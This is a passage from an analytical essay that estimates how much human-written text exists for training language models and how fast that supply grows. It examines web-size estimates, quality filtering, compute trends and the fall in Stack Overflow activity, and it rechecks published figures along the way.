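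DeepSeek's models became sparser, with the share of parameters that are active falling from 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro about a year and a half later. Tokens per total parameter hardly changed, so tokens per active parameter rose from 400 to about 670, which is an r of 1.4 a year. DeepSeek's training text grew 2.2-fold over the period. Growth in compute accounts for a factor of about 1.7, and greater sparsity for most of the rest. If r were also 1.4 for other developers while compute grew fivefold a year, G would be about 2.6.

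### Reinforcement learning uses compute but little human text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and the training program rewards successful attempts. The attempts take a lot of compute, but people need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 used tens of millions of tokens of human-made data for reinforcement learning and generated trillions of tokens from them.

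If half of a run's compute moves from pre-training to reinforcement learning, the run needs 29% less text. If pre-training's share of compute halves every three years, the share is multiplied each year by p, about 0.8. With total compute growing fivefold a year, the yearly growth factor for training data, G, then falls from 2.2 to 2.0. The shift would therefore change a forecast substantially only if it continued for years or also slowed the growth of compute.

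OpenAI's models provide some evidence of such a shift. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a roughly millionfold increase in pre-training from GPT-1 to GPT-4, then little further increase except in GPT-4.5, which used about ten times more and was later retired by OpenAI. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the earlier pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the drop to OpenAI's focus on later stages of training and expected the company's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

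How long the shift lasts depends on the returns from reinforcement learning. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that it takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times more compute to run a model. Epoch AI accepts parts of his argument but says there is little data on this scaling. If Ord is right, developers have a reason to move compute back to pre-training, which would raise demand for text again.

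Running models also competes with training for compute. *AI in 2030* estimates that 60 to 80% of compute goes to running models, and argues that the balance should stay fairly even because developers can trade one use for the other at about the same rate. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for generated tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Developers may respond by giving less compute to training or by training smaller models on more text, so demand for training text could rise or fall.

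### Limits on time, chips, power and money

Compute has grown partly because training runs have become longer, by about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. Runs longer than about nine months make little sense, because a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can overtake them. If the trend continued, the largest runs would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. *AI in 2030* cites reports that durations had already settled at about two months. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless developers added chips faster, and G would fall to 1.9.

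The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have grown. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. It also reports some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Training runs can outgrow the chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. *AI in 2030* estimates that a leading run uses about 2.5% of all installed AI computing power while it is under way. If runs grow fivefold a year and the installed total grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% after five years. Because several companies compete for the same chips, fivefold growth would probably have to end well before 2030.

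A company can also move compute from experiments to its final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs at about 10% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The room for growth is limited, though, because developers use the experiments to decide how to train the next model.

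Plans for data centers suggest growth between the two rates. According to Epoch AI, the record computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *Trends in AI* expects slower growth, from the equivalent of 1.5 million of NVIDIA's H100 chips at the largest site now to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion by January 2028. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's plans imply about 2.5-fold growth a year in data-center power to 2027, compared with threefold from 2023 to 2025. If present trends continue, the largest training runs will need about 10 gigawatts by 2030. Only the largest power plants produce that much, so developers would probably have to spread the runs over several sites.

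Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is still rising threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. If chips also deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, the computing power they buy could grow roughly 4.5- to 6-fold a year, although companies that rent computing power may not get the full gain. This spending growth may become harder to fund. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

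### A plausible range for 2027 to 2030

The table combines these factors using G = √(c × p × r), assuming no shortage of text. The last column shows how much larger training sets would be in 2030 than in 2027.

| Assumption | c | p | r | G | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute follows chip supply, and pre-training's share halves in three years | 2.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8× |
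| Compute follows chip supply | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 4× |
| Runs stop getting longer, other compute growth continues | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 7× |
| Compute stays on its trend since 2020 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 | 11× |
| Compute stays on trend, and models keep getting sparser | 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 19× |

A G between 1.4 and 2.6 is therefore plausible for 2027 to 2030, and values near 1.9 are the easiest to defend. G could stay at its historical rate of 2.4, but only if the full compute trend continues or tokens per parameter keep rising. It could also fall below 1.4 if the companies that don't disclose their training-set sizes have stopped enlarging their sets, as developers of the largest disclosed sets seem to have done.

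## How much usable text already exists?

How long training sets can keep growing at any of these rates depends on how much text exists to collect. The whole web has no definite size, because servers can create pages on demand. Stanford NLP's *Index size and estimation* gives the example of Yahoo, whose servers answered any made-up address with a valid page explaining that no such page existed. Villalobos and colleagues therefore start with the indexed web, the pages that search engines list, and use Google's index to approximate it. Google doesn't publish the size of its index, so they estimate it from the number of search results for a set of words.

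### Counting pages by word frequency

The method comes from van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder (2016), in *Estimating search engine index size variability*. Suppose a researcher has 500,000 web pages and finds the word "are" on half of them. If a search engine reports 1 million results for "are", its index probably holds about 2 million pages. In general,

|C| = d_C(w) × |T| / d_T(w)

Here |T| is the number of pages in the researcher's collection, d_T(w) is the number of those that contain the word w, d_C(w) is the number of search results, and |C| is the estimated size of the index.

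A single word gives an unreliable estimate, so van den Bosch and colleagues averaged the results for 28 words, from "and" to rare words such as "reticular". They tested the method on four collections of known size. The estimate was 3.6% too high for Wikipedia, 126% too high for a set of New York Times articles, and 1.3% too low for a fresh sample from the web directory that had supplied their word frequencies. The method can therefore be accurate, but only if the indexed text resembles the text that supplied the word frequencies.

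Villalobos and colleagues used the frequencies of 100 words in RefinedWeb, a collection of cleaned English web pages described in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). Their median estimate was 250 billion pages and their mean was 330 billion, with a 95% interval of 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

The weakest input is the number of search results. A search engine usually stops scanning its index once it has enough matches, and it estimates the rest. Van den Bosch and colleagues sent the same 28 words to Google every day for almost nine years. Their estimate of the index's size peaked at 49 billion pages in December 2011, fell below 2 billion in November 2014, and was back at 46 billion six weeks later. Twenty of 24 changes Google announced to its systems coincided with a jump or drop in the estimate. Villalobos and colleagues got their counts from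 Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page.

*The size of the World Wide Web (The Internet)* (2025), a website that runs the method daily, last estimated that the indexed web had at least 3.98 billion pages, about a sixtieth of 250 billion. The figure is intended as a minimum and dates from the day in January 2025 when the site stopped receiving data from Google, so it is weak evidence that the web is small. But it shows how much the estimate can change with the search counts.

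The US government's antitrust case against Google provides better support. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023), a government lawyer suggested to Pandurang Nayak of Google that Google's index held about 400 billion documents in 2020. Nayak replied, "I don't know the specific number, but maybe," and confirmed that the number had fallen for a time. He was far from confirming the figure, but 400 billion is well inside Villalobos and colleagues' interval and does not depend on search counts.

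### From pages to tokens

The average page in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open training sets, had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. Villalobos and colleagues use an average of 7,000 bytes, which is close to the mean of 7.3 kilobytes in a 1999 study that *Future Web Growth and its Consequences for Web Search Architectures* (2013) cites. The median in the 1999 study was under 1 kilobyte, so most of the text was on a minority of long pages.

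At about 4 bytes per token, the central values give

250 × 10⁹ pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues report 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. They drew each input at random from a range of plausible values, and two of the ranges extend further in the direction that gives more tokens, which probably explains the higher figure. The number of pages could be nearly five times the median but is unlikely to be less than 40% of it. A token could be as short as 2 bytes, since tokenizers split code, mathematics and some other languages into smaller pieces than English prose.

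The same arithmetic reproduces their estimate of 130 trillion tokens for Common Crawl. The archive has over 250 billion page captures but only 75 billion distinct addresses, because its crawler visits many pages repeatedly.

*Web Archive Analytics* (2021) implies a much smaller stock than Villalobos and colleagues estimate. It puts all indexed pages at 1.8 petabytes or more, including HTML code, while their central values give nearly that much in plain text alone. If text makes up a twentieth to a tenth of a page's size, as Villalobos and colleagues estimate, 1.8 petabytes would contain only 22 to 45 trillion tokens. This is hard to reconcile with *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), which contains 24 trillion tokens of filtered English text from Common Crawl alone.

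### Private text, images and video

The table gives Villalobos and colleagues' estimates before any allowance for quality. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

| Stock | Trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Closed platforms such as Facebook | 760 | none given |
| Instant messages | over 1,000 | none given |
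| Whole web, including private platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images | 300 | none given |
| Video | 1,350 | none given |

One estimate of the text on the whole web starts with the amount people uploaded in 2024, estimated at between 180 and 500 trillion tokens. That amount is scaled by the number of internet users in each of the other years, and the years are added up. The total is roughly ten years of uploads at the 2024 rate. It is an upper bound because deleted text is not subtracted.

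For closed platforms, they estimate the amount of text on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and, as a check, on Reddit, which is public. They divide each amount by the platform's share of web traffic to get four estimates of the total for all platforms. These range from 140 trillion tokens, based on Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook, and their average is 760 trillion. The Reddit calculation seems to contain an error. Their counts of posts and comments would produce about 5 billion tokens a year, but they report 75 billion. Using the lower figure would halve the average. They consider these estimates accurate only to within a factor of ten.

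Villalobos and colleagues' estimate for messages is probably too low. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and a sample of WhatsApp messages averaged 5.66 words. The paper converts this to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7, which would raise the yearly total from 165 trillion tokens to 260 trillion. Email could add about 625 trillion tokens a year if a tenth of all emails are unique and contain 50 words each.

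A developer is unlikely to get most of this private text. Several competing companies hold it, and training on it would violate the privacy of the people who wrote it. Much of it may also be poor training material, since chat messages are short and depend on context.

Images and video have to be converted into text tokens before they can be compared with text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study which found that an image contains at least as much information as three tokens of text, but programs that prepare images for a model often use hundreds of tokens per image. Villalobos and colleagues use a middle value of about 30. Ten years of photographs, at one to two trillion a year, would then amount to 300 to 600 trillion tokens. Most of those photographs are probably on people's phones rather than on the public web.

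Villalobos and colleagues count each second of video as one image. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or nearly 1 trillion seconds a year. Ten years at that rate would be about 300 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues give 100 trillion. They then scale up from YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to all video. Starting from 300 trillion, the total would be about 4,000 trillion tokens, three times their published figure and eight times the indexed web. They also note that most of the useful information in video may be speech, which comes to at most 4 or 5 tokens a second and would reduce the total to about 600 trillion. They conclude that video would not change the forecast much, but that depends on how much a language model can learn from pictures, which the conversion doesn't measure.

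### The quality cut

Most web text is poor training material, such as spam, menus, keyword lists and copies of other pages. Based on two sets of experiments, Villalobos and colleagues are 95% confident that developers can use between 10 and 40% of the web's text, after removing duplicates, without making models much worse.

In the first, Penedo and colleagues built RefinedWeb from Common Crawl. They blocked fraudulent and adult sites, extracted the main text of each page and kept only English, which left 48% of the documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages with heavy repetition, odd lengths or too many symbols, and to delete lines such as navigation buttons, which left 23%. Finally, they removed near-duplicates and any passage of more than 50 tokens that appeared elsewhere, leaving about 12% of the original documents and 5 trillion tokens.

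To test whether the cleaning helped, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on the text from each stage and measured their average accuracy on six tasks. Accuracy was 52.7% with the extracted English text, 54.3% after filtering, and 56.2% after both filtering and deduplication. A model trained on The Pile, a collection of text from hand-picked sources, scored 53.4%.

Villalobos and colleagues say the filters remove around 30% of the text, but Penedo and colleagues report 50.8% for filtering alone and 75.4% for filtering and deduplication together.

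In the other experiments, described in *When Less is More* (2023), researchers ranked documents by perplexity, which measures how badly an existing model predicts a text. They kept 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the documents, taken from the top, middle or bottom of the ranking, and trained a model from scratch on each selection. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the best result came from keeping half of a set that ordinary filtering had already cut to 20% of its original size, which left 10% of the raw text. Using the rest seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the best tenth.

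Villalobos and colleagues don't show how they derived their range of 10 to 40% from these results. If filters keep 70% of the deduplicated text and perplexity ranking keeps half of that, 35% remains. With Penedo and colleagues' own removal rate, about 25% remains. Both are within the range, so the wrong figure for RefinedWeb makes little difference. It matters more that both experiments started from Common Crawl. Google leaves some poor pages out of its index, so the usable share of the indexed web could be larger than that of Common Crawl.

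### The effective stock

For the effective stock, Villalobos and colleagues apply the quality cut to the indexed web and then multiply by two to five to allow for useful repetition. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives

510 trillion × 0.20 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens

Villalobos and colleagues give a rounded estimate of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If the three inputs are independent, their ranges imply an interval of roughly 80 to 1,300 trillion, and about three-quarters of the variance comes from the size of the indexed web. A better count of pages would therefore narrow the forecast more than further research on filtering would, if the 10 to 40% range for filtering is right.

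They expect training sets to match the stock in 2028, at about 400 trillion tokens. That figure fits this estimate, since 320 trillion tokens growing at 5% a year would reach about 390 trillion in four years.

But this calculation doesn't account for duplicates. The quality cut applies to text with duplicates already removed, while the 510 trillion tokens count every page in the index, including copies at different addresses. Van den Bosch and colleagues cite an older finding that about a third of web pages were duplicates. If that is still true of Google's index, the effective stock is closer to 210 trillion tokens.

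### What people have extracted from Common Crawl

Researchers have already filtered most of Common Crawl several times, so their collections are a check on the quality cut. The overall shares of documents kept are hard to compare because most of these projects keep only English. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that URL, rule-based and language filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, or 15%, before deduplication. The language filter removed only 2.5% of the pool. Since about 55% of Common Crawl pages are not in English, the rules for length, symbols and repetition must already have removed most of those pages. If English made up 45% of the original pool, roughly a third of the English documents passed the filters. In RefinedWeb, about a quarter of English documents remained after deduplication.

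Comparing token counts avoids this problem. English makes up 45% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens at distinct addresses, or about 58 trillion tokens. The table compares five English collections with that amount. The percentages are approximate, because the collections cover different years and some still contain many duplicates.

| Collection | Trillions of tokens | Share of Common Crawl's English text | Treatment of near-duplicates | Source |
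|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential-Web | 24 | 41% | Removed within each crawl | Hojel and colleagues |
| DCLM-RefinedWeb | 24 | 41% | Many remain | *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* |
| FineWeb | 15 | 26% | Removed within each crawl | *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) |
| RefinedWeb | 5 | 9% | Removed within and largely across crawls | Penedo and colleagues |
| Nemotron-CC, without generated text | 4.4 | 8% | Removed across crawls | *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* |

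The Nemotron-CC dataset has 6.3 trillion tokens, but a model generated 1.9 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. Counting every token as human-written would overstate the amount of human text in the dataset by more than 40%.

DCLM-RefinedWeb comes from a larger pool, described in *DataComp-LM* (2024), that contains the text of every Common Crawl release from 2013 to 2022. The compressed files take up 340 terabytes. If compression shrinks web text to about a third of its size, the pool has some 250 trillion tokens, including every repeat visit to a page. *Dolma* (2024) reports that 53% of the Common Crawl pages gathered for the Dolma collection were removed because their addresses were duplicates. Removing the same share from this pool would leave about 120 trillion tokens, close to Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of 130 trillion for Common Crawl.

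Deduplication accounts for much of the difference in size between large and small collections. A page that Common Crawl captured in ten different years, with small changes each time, can appear ten times in FineWeb or Essential-Web. Essential-Web's 24 trillion tokens are therefore an upper limit on the distinct text that its filters accept.

*RedPajama* (2024) describes a collection that supplies raw documents with quality scores and duplicate labels, so users can choose their own filter. Its second version has 20 trillion tokens after deduplication. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* uses a much stricter filter for its comparisons, keeping only the best-scoring 10% of tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. That leaves 2.4 trillion tokens, or 4% of Common Crawl's English text.

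The range of 10 to 40% therefore describes fairly loose filtering, while strict filtering or thorough deduplication keeps 4 to 9%. At 4 to 9%, the indexed web would contain about 20 to 46 trillion usable tokens, and repeating them in training would raise the effective stock to between 65 and 150 trillion. The largest disclosed training sets, at 27 to 36 trillion tokens, would already be about as large as the usable text before repetition. This comparison is rough because those sets also contain code and may contain generated text.

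Books, scientific papers and encyclopedias lose much less in cleaning than ordinary web pages do, but they add little to the total. The 2022 forecast put high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half of it from curated sources such as these, which suggests they contain around 5 trillion. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a collection of 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Cleaning kept 99.7% of its German Wikipedia documents but removed half of the tokens.

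### Languages other than English

The word-frequency estimate is most uncertain for languages other than English. RefinedWeb contains only English pages, so its word frequencies are mainly useful for estimating how many English pages Google lists. Extending that estimate to all languages requires knowing what share of the web is in English. Villalobos and colleagues use Common Crawl's 45% as their reference, but also cite estimates of 58.8% and about 20% from two other sources. They calculate that using the 20% share would make the total 2.25 times as large.

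Growth in the non-English web would not add a proportionate amount of usable text. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes how one Common Crawl release was filtered for a German model. A language filter identified 19.2 million of the 2.3 billion documents as German. Further filtering and deduplication left 1.9 million, or 10% of the German documents, whereas RefinedWeb kept about a quarter of its English documents. The two projects used different rules, so German pages aren't necessarily worse. Penedo and colleagues warn that filters have to be adapted to each language, because rules designed for English can remove too much text in other languages.

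Token counts also exaggerate the amount of text in some languages. With GPT-2's tokenizer, a token covers about 4.2 characters of English web text but only 2.5 characters of EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages.

Researchers could use the same word-frequency method to estimate the amount of text in each language separately. *Estimation of English and non-English Language Use on the WWW* did this for the search engine AltaVista from 1996 to 2000 and reports an accuracy of about 10%. Repeating this would be harder now because Google makes it difficult to collect its search counts automatically.

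### Have quality standards risen?

Filters have become stricter since 2023, mainly because developers now use models to judge text. Penedo and colleagues avoided machine-learning filters, except for identifying language, because they feared adding bias. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline, a later, smaller selection from DCLM-RefinedWeb, gives higher scores to pages that resemble forum explanations and examples of following instructions. For the German model of 2026, the developers scored text that had already passed the ordinary filters. The lowest threshold kept 48% of the words, the next kept 17%, and the strictest kept 4%.

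Revising a dataset can change its token count substantially. *The FineWeb Datasets* lists 3 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in version 1.6 of Dolma and 1.2 trillion, 60% less, in version 1.7.

The loosely filtered collections have grown over the same years, from RefinedWeb's 5 trillion tokens to Essential-Web's 24 trillion. A developer with plenty of text can reject most of it, while one who needs a larger training set can filter less strictly. Penedo and colleagues reported making this tradeoff. Combining their filters with those of an older collection, C4, gave text that might have been slightly better than RefinedWeb, but too little of it for their target of 3 to 6 trillion tokens. Strict filters are therefore partly a sign that text is still abundant. If it became scarce, developers would probably accept some of the pages they now reject, which would increase the usable stock but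 somewhat lower its quality.

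## How much new text do people write each year?

The usable stock grows as people write more, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate its net growth rate, g, at between 0 and 10% a year. Nobody measures this rate directly, so they inferred the range from quantities that should rise or fall with the amount of text on the web. These quantities lead to quite different estimates.

### The evidence for 0 to 10%

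| Measure | Change per year | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users | +2 to 4% | New users may write more or less than existing ones |
| Text per web page | +2 to 4% | Longer pages may just have more clutter |
| Wikipedia pages | +2.6% | It is one site, with strict rules about what to include |
| Internet traffic | +24% in 2016 | Most traffic is video |
| Links that stop working | 2 to 16% lost | Some of the content moves to a new address |
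| Google's index | No clear trend | Google may limit its size |

If the number of web pages grows as fast as the number of internet users, and each page gets longer, the stock of text grows by 4 to 8% a year. The text on the average Common Crawl page grew by 3.8% a year between 2013 and 2021, which supports the top of the range for growth in page length.

Recent counts of internet users mostly fit the range too. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet in 2026, up about 3% from 6.1 billion in 2025. A year earlier, ITU's *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) reported a rise of more than 240 million, or about 4%. DataReportal's *Digital Around the World* gives only 0.9% for the year to October 2026, but notes that reporting delays probably make the real rate meaningfully higher.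 Since 76% of people are already online, growth must eventually slow to that of the world's population, which is under 1%.

Internet traffic is useful only as an upper bound on how much new text people write. An hour of high-definition video can take up as many bytes as a few thousand books, so traffic can grow by a quarter in a year when people write hardly any more than before.

Google's index should be the best evidence, since it is the stock that Villalobos and colleagues are trying to measure. They were surprised to find no upward trend in it and suggest three explanations. New pages may roughly balance the pages that disappear, Google may keep its index to a fixed size by dropping the least useful pages, or the estimates may miss growth outside the West. A simpler explanation is that the measurements may be too noisy to show a trend. At 5% a year, the index would have grown by about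 55% over the nine years of daily estimates, much less than the swings in those estimates.

The rate of link loss is also uncertain, because several of the studies behind the range of 2 to 16% tracked links in academic journals, and one tracked links in the New York Times. Ordinary pages may disappear faster than pages that someone thought worth citing.

Deletion also matters less to a developer than to someone browsing the web. Common Crawl keeps its copy of a page after the original is gone, and a company that has crawled the web for years has its own archive. The text available to that company therefore grows each year by nearly all of what it collects. This is a reason to expect g to be higher for developers than the size of the live web suggests.

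### Estimating new text from the number of users

Villalobos and colleagues also have a second model, which estimates annual production from the number of people online:

P(y) = H(y) × s(y) × w

Here P is the text people upload in year y, H is the world's population, s is the share of people online, and w is the amount of text an average user uploads in a year. The share online follows an S-shaped curve:

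s(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.15 × (y − 2016)))

This curve passes 50% in 2016 and reaches 82% in 2026, somewhat above the 76% ITU reports. With population growth included, the number of users in the model grows by about 3.6% in 2026, close to ITU's estimate.

The model's estimate for 2024, 180 to 500 trillion tokens, works out to 31,000 to 86,000 tokens for each of the 5.8 billion people online that year, or about 70 to 190 words a day. Someone who sends a few messages and an email every day writes about that much.

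The weakest assumption is that w, the amount the average internet user writes, stays constant. Villalobos and colleagues say that w really depends on culture, income and habits, and that they hold it fixed for simplicity. They tested the shape of the model on monthly submissions to Reddit, a large public discussion site. An exponential curve multiplied by an S-shaped one fitted better than either did alone. This is weak evidence that w is constant, because a curve with more adjustable parameters usually fits better and the number of submissions depends heavily on how popular Reddit is.

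In this model, g should also fall over time because the accumulated text grows faster than the yearly addition to it, even though people write more each year. Total uploads to date were about ten times the 2024 amount, so without deletions the stock would have grown by roughly 10% that year. The same formula gives about 7% by 2030. The 2022 edition of *Will we run out of data?* extended this reasoning and projected that growth would slow to 1% by 2100.

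### Why most new text never reaches the indexed web

The estimate that people upload 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year seems too high to fit the rest of the forecast. If the indexed web holds 510 trillion tokens and grows by at most 10% a year, it gains no more than about 50 trillion tokens a year.

Both estimates can be right, because most of what people write online is private. Messages on Meta's apps alone come to roughly 260 trillion tokens a year. Even Reddit, a site built for public discussion, counted more private messages and chats (3.9 billion) than public posts and comments (2.2 billion) in the second half of 2025. Search engines also leave many public pages out of their indexes because the pages are copies or spam. For the indexed web to grow by 10%, between a tenth and a little over a quarter of all uploaded text would have to reach it.

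Some public text disappears soon after people write it. Reddit reports that moderators, administrators and authors removed about 154 million posts and comments in the same six months, equal to 7% of the number created.

The estimate for email alone, 625 trillion tokens a year, is higher than the upper limit for all uploads. That email estimate implies that every internet user writes about five original emails a day, which seems too many. Either it is too high or the user-based model covers only part of what people write.

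### Rechecking the platform estimates

Some of the yearly totals that Villalobos and colleagues give for social media platforms don't follow from their inputs, so the table shows recalculated totals.

| Platform | Inputs | Published total (trillions of tokens a year) | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users, each writing one 60-token post and five 26-token comments a month | 10 | 6.8 |
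| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute of 8 to 16 tokens | 0.8 | 0.3–0.6 |
| Twitter | 300 million users, each writing 1.3 posts a day of 7 tokens | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Reddit | 60,000 posts of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens a day | 0.075 | 0.005 |

The differences for Facebook and Twitter are small enough to be due to rounding. For Instagram, the paper converts 66,000 posts a minute into about 100 million a year, which is close to the number of posts per day. The correct yearly number is 35 billion.

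For Reddit, the error seems to be in the inputs, not the total. Villalobos and colleagues cite *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which covers Reddit's public posts and comments from 2005 to 2019. By April 2019, the dataset was growing by over 500,000 posts and 5 million comments a day, about ten times the counts in the table. Those numbers give about 47 billion tokens a year, fairly close to the published 75 billion.

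Newer figures from Reddit also support the published total. The 2.2 billion posts and comments in half a year come to about 100 billion tokens a year if their average length hasn't changed. By March 2026, Reddit had more than 25 billion posts and comments, or about 590 billion tokens, which is close to the published estimate of 600 billion. Correcting the Reddit inputs therefore removes most of the error.

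Together, the four recalculated rates lower the estimate for text on closed platforms from 760 trillion tokens to about 440 trillion, using the larger counts for Reddit. This difference is well within the factor of ten that Villalobos and colleagues allow for.

The true number could also be higher. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) refers to "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter, while the inputs in the table imply only about 63 billion. Many of the pieces Meta counts may be photographs or videos with no text, but if they were mostly text, the two platforms would produce at least three times as much text as the table suggests.

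The average length of a tweet is also uncertain. The 2022 edition assumed 10 to 50 words, while the revision assumed 7 tokens. That difference changes Twitter's total by a factor of about 2 to 9, even if the number of tweets is right.

### New high-quality text, source by source

Most social media posts would be poor training material even if developers could get them. The amount of new text from the sources developers value most is a better guide to what they gain each year. The table gives a rough estimate, and each central value is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale.

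| Source | New items a year | Tokens per item | Low (billions of tokens) | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.5–4 million | 140,000 | 70 | 200 | 560 |
| Scientific papers in English | 9 million | 7,500–15,500 | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| News articles | 110 million–1.1 billion | 650 | 70 | 220 | 710 |
| Blog posts, usable part | 2.7 billion before filtering | 125–1,250 | 35 | 220 | 1,400 |
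| Wikipedia | 2.6% growth | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Public code | 10–28% growth | – | 140 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Forums, usable part | 9–44 billion posts before filtering | 23 | 20 | 90 | 400 |
| Court and government documents | 5–50 million | 4,450 | 20 | 70 | 220 |
| **Total** | | | **430** | **1,300** | **4,600** |

The range for books comes from Villalobos and colleagues, who say they distrust it. They also start from a count of 1 million new books in 1996, which would grow to about 3.2 million in 2026 at 4% a year. A sample of digitized books in their appendix averages about 140,000 tokens each. New books may be hard for developers to get, since only some are available digitally and most are under copyright.

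By one estimate, up to 170 million academic papers existed in English by 2022 and the number grows by 4.5% a year, which gives roughly 9 million new papers in 2026. Papers in The Pile average about 6,000 words, or 7,500 tokens. Preprints in another sample are twice as long in tokens, partly because mathematical notation splits into many short tokens.

The figure of 7.5 million blog posts a day is another that Villalobos and colleagues found repeated across the internet without a clear origin. They assume 100 to 1,000 words per post. The estimate here assumes that 10 to 40% of the text is usable, the same range they apply to the rest of the web.

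The range for code starts from two archives, which held 21 and 65 terabytes. If a quarter of each is source code and the rest is mostly old versions of the same files, they contain between 1.4 and 4.3 trillion tokens. The upper growth rate is 28%, the increase in Zhipu AI's collection of distinct code. That increase took only about six months, but part of it came from collecting older code more thoroughly. The lower rate is an assumption.

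The other counts are mostly guesses. The news estimate assumes between 300,000 and 3 million articles a day, each as long as an average page in RefinedWeb. The forum estimate assumes that Reddit has between a tenth and a half of all public discussion. The number of court and government documents is little more than an order-of-magnitude guess, and a typical court document in the appendix is about 4,450 tokens long. Wikipedia adds little to the total. If all its language editions hold about 30 billion tokens, annual growth of 2.6% adds less than 1 billion.

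The largest disclosed training sets hold 15 to 36 trillion tokens. At the central estimate of 1.3 trillion tokens a year, people would need about 12 years to write enough text for the smallest of these sets and 28 years for the largest. Even at the high estimate, the smallest would take more than three years. Developers who want much larger training sets therefore depend almost entirely on older text they have not yet used.

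The central total adds about 1.3% a year, before deletions, to the usable part of the indexed web, which is about 100 trillion tokens after a 20% quality cut. Much stricter filters leave 20 to 46 trillion tokens, which the same total would increase by 3 to 7% a year. The 1.3% figure is probably too low for the whole web, because the table leaves out many pages that pass a loose filter, such as company websites, manuals and product reviews.

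The growth of Common Crawl gives an upper estimate of how much new text people write each year. The 2022 edition assumed that half of the pages in each monthly crawl were new to the archive and estimated that these pages added 8 to 44 trillion words a year, or 10 to 55 trillion tokens. If a fifth of those tokens were usable, that would be 2 to 11 trillion a year. But pages that are new to the archive can be many years old, so the amount people wrote that year must be lower.

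Professional writing may grow at a steadier rate than other writing. Villalobos and colleagues assumed in 2022 that books, papers and code grow by 4 to 5% a year, in line with the world economy, because the number of people paid to write them depends on what a society can afford. Rich countries have spent about 2% of their income on research and development for two decades, and the growth in scientific papers fits the assumption, but the assumed rate looks too low for code.

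### The decline of Stack Overflow

All of these estimates assume that people keep writing in public at about the same rate. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, they have nearly stopped. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives yearly counts from the site's own public database:

| Year | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
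| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,322 |

The number of questions fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025. The real decline is probably a little steeper, because these counts leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted.

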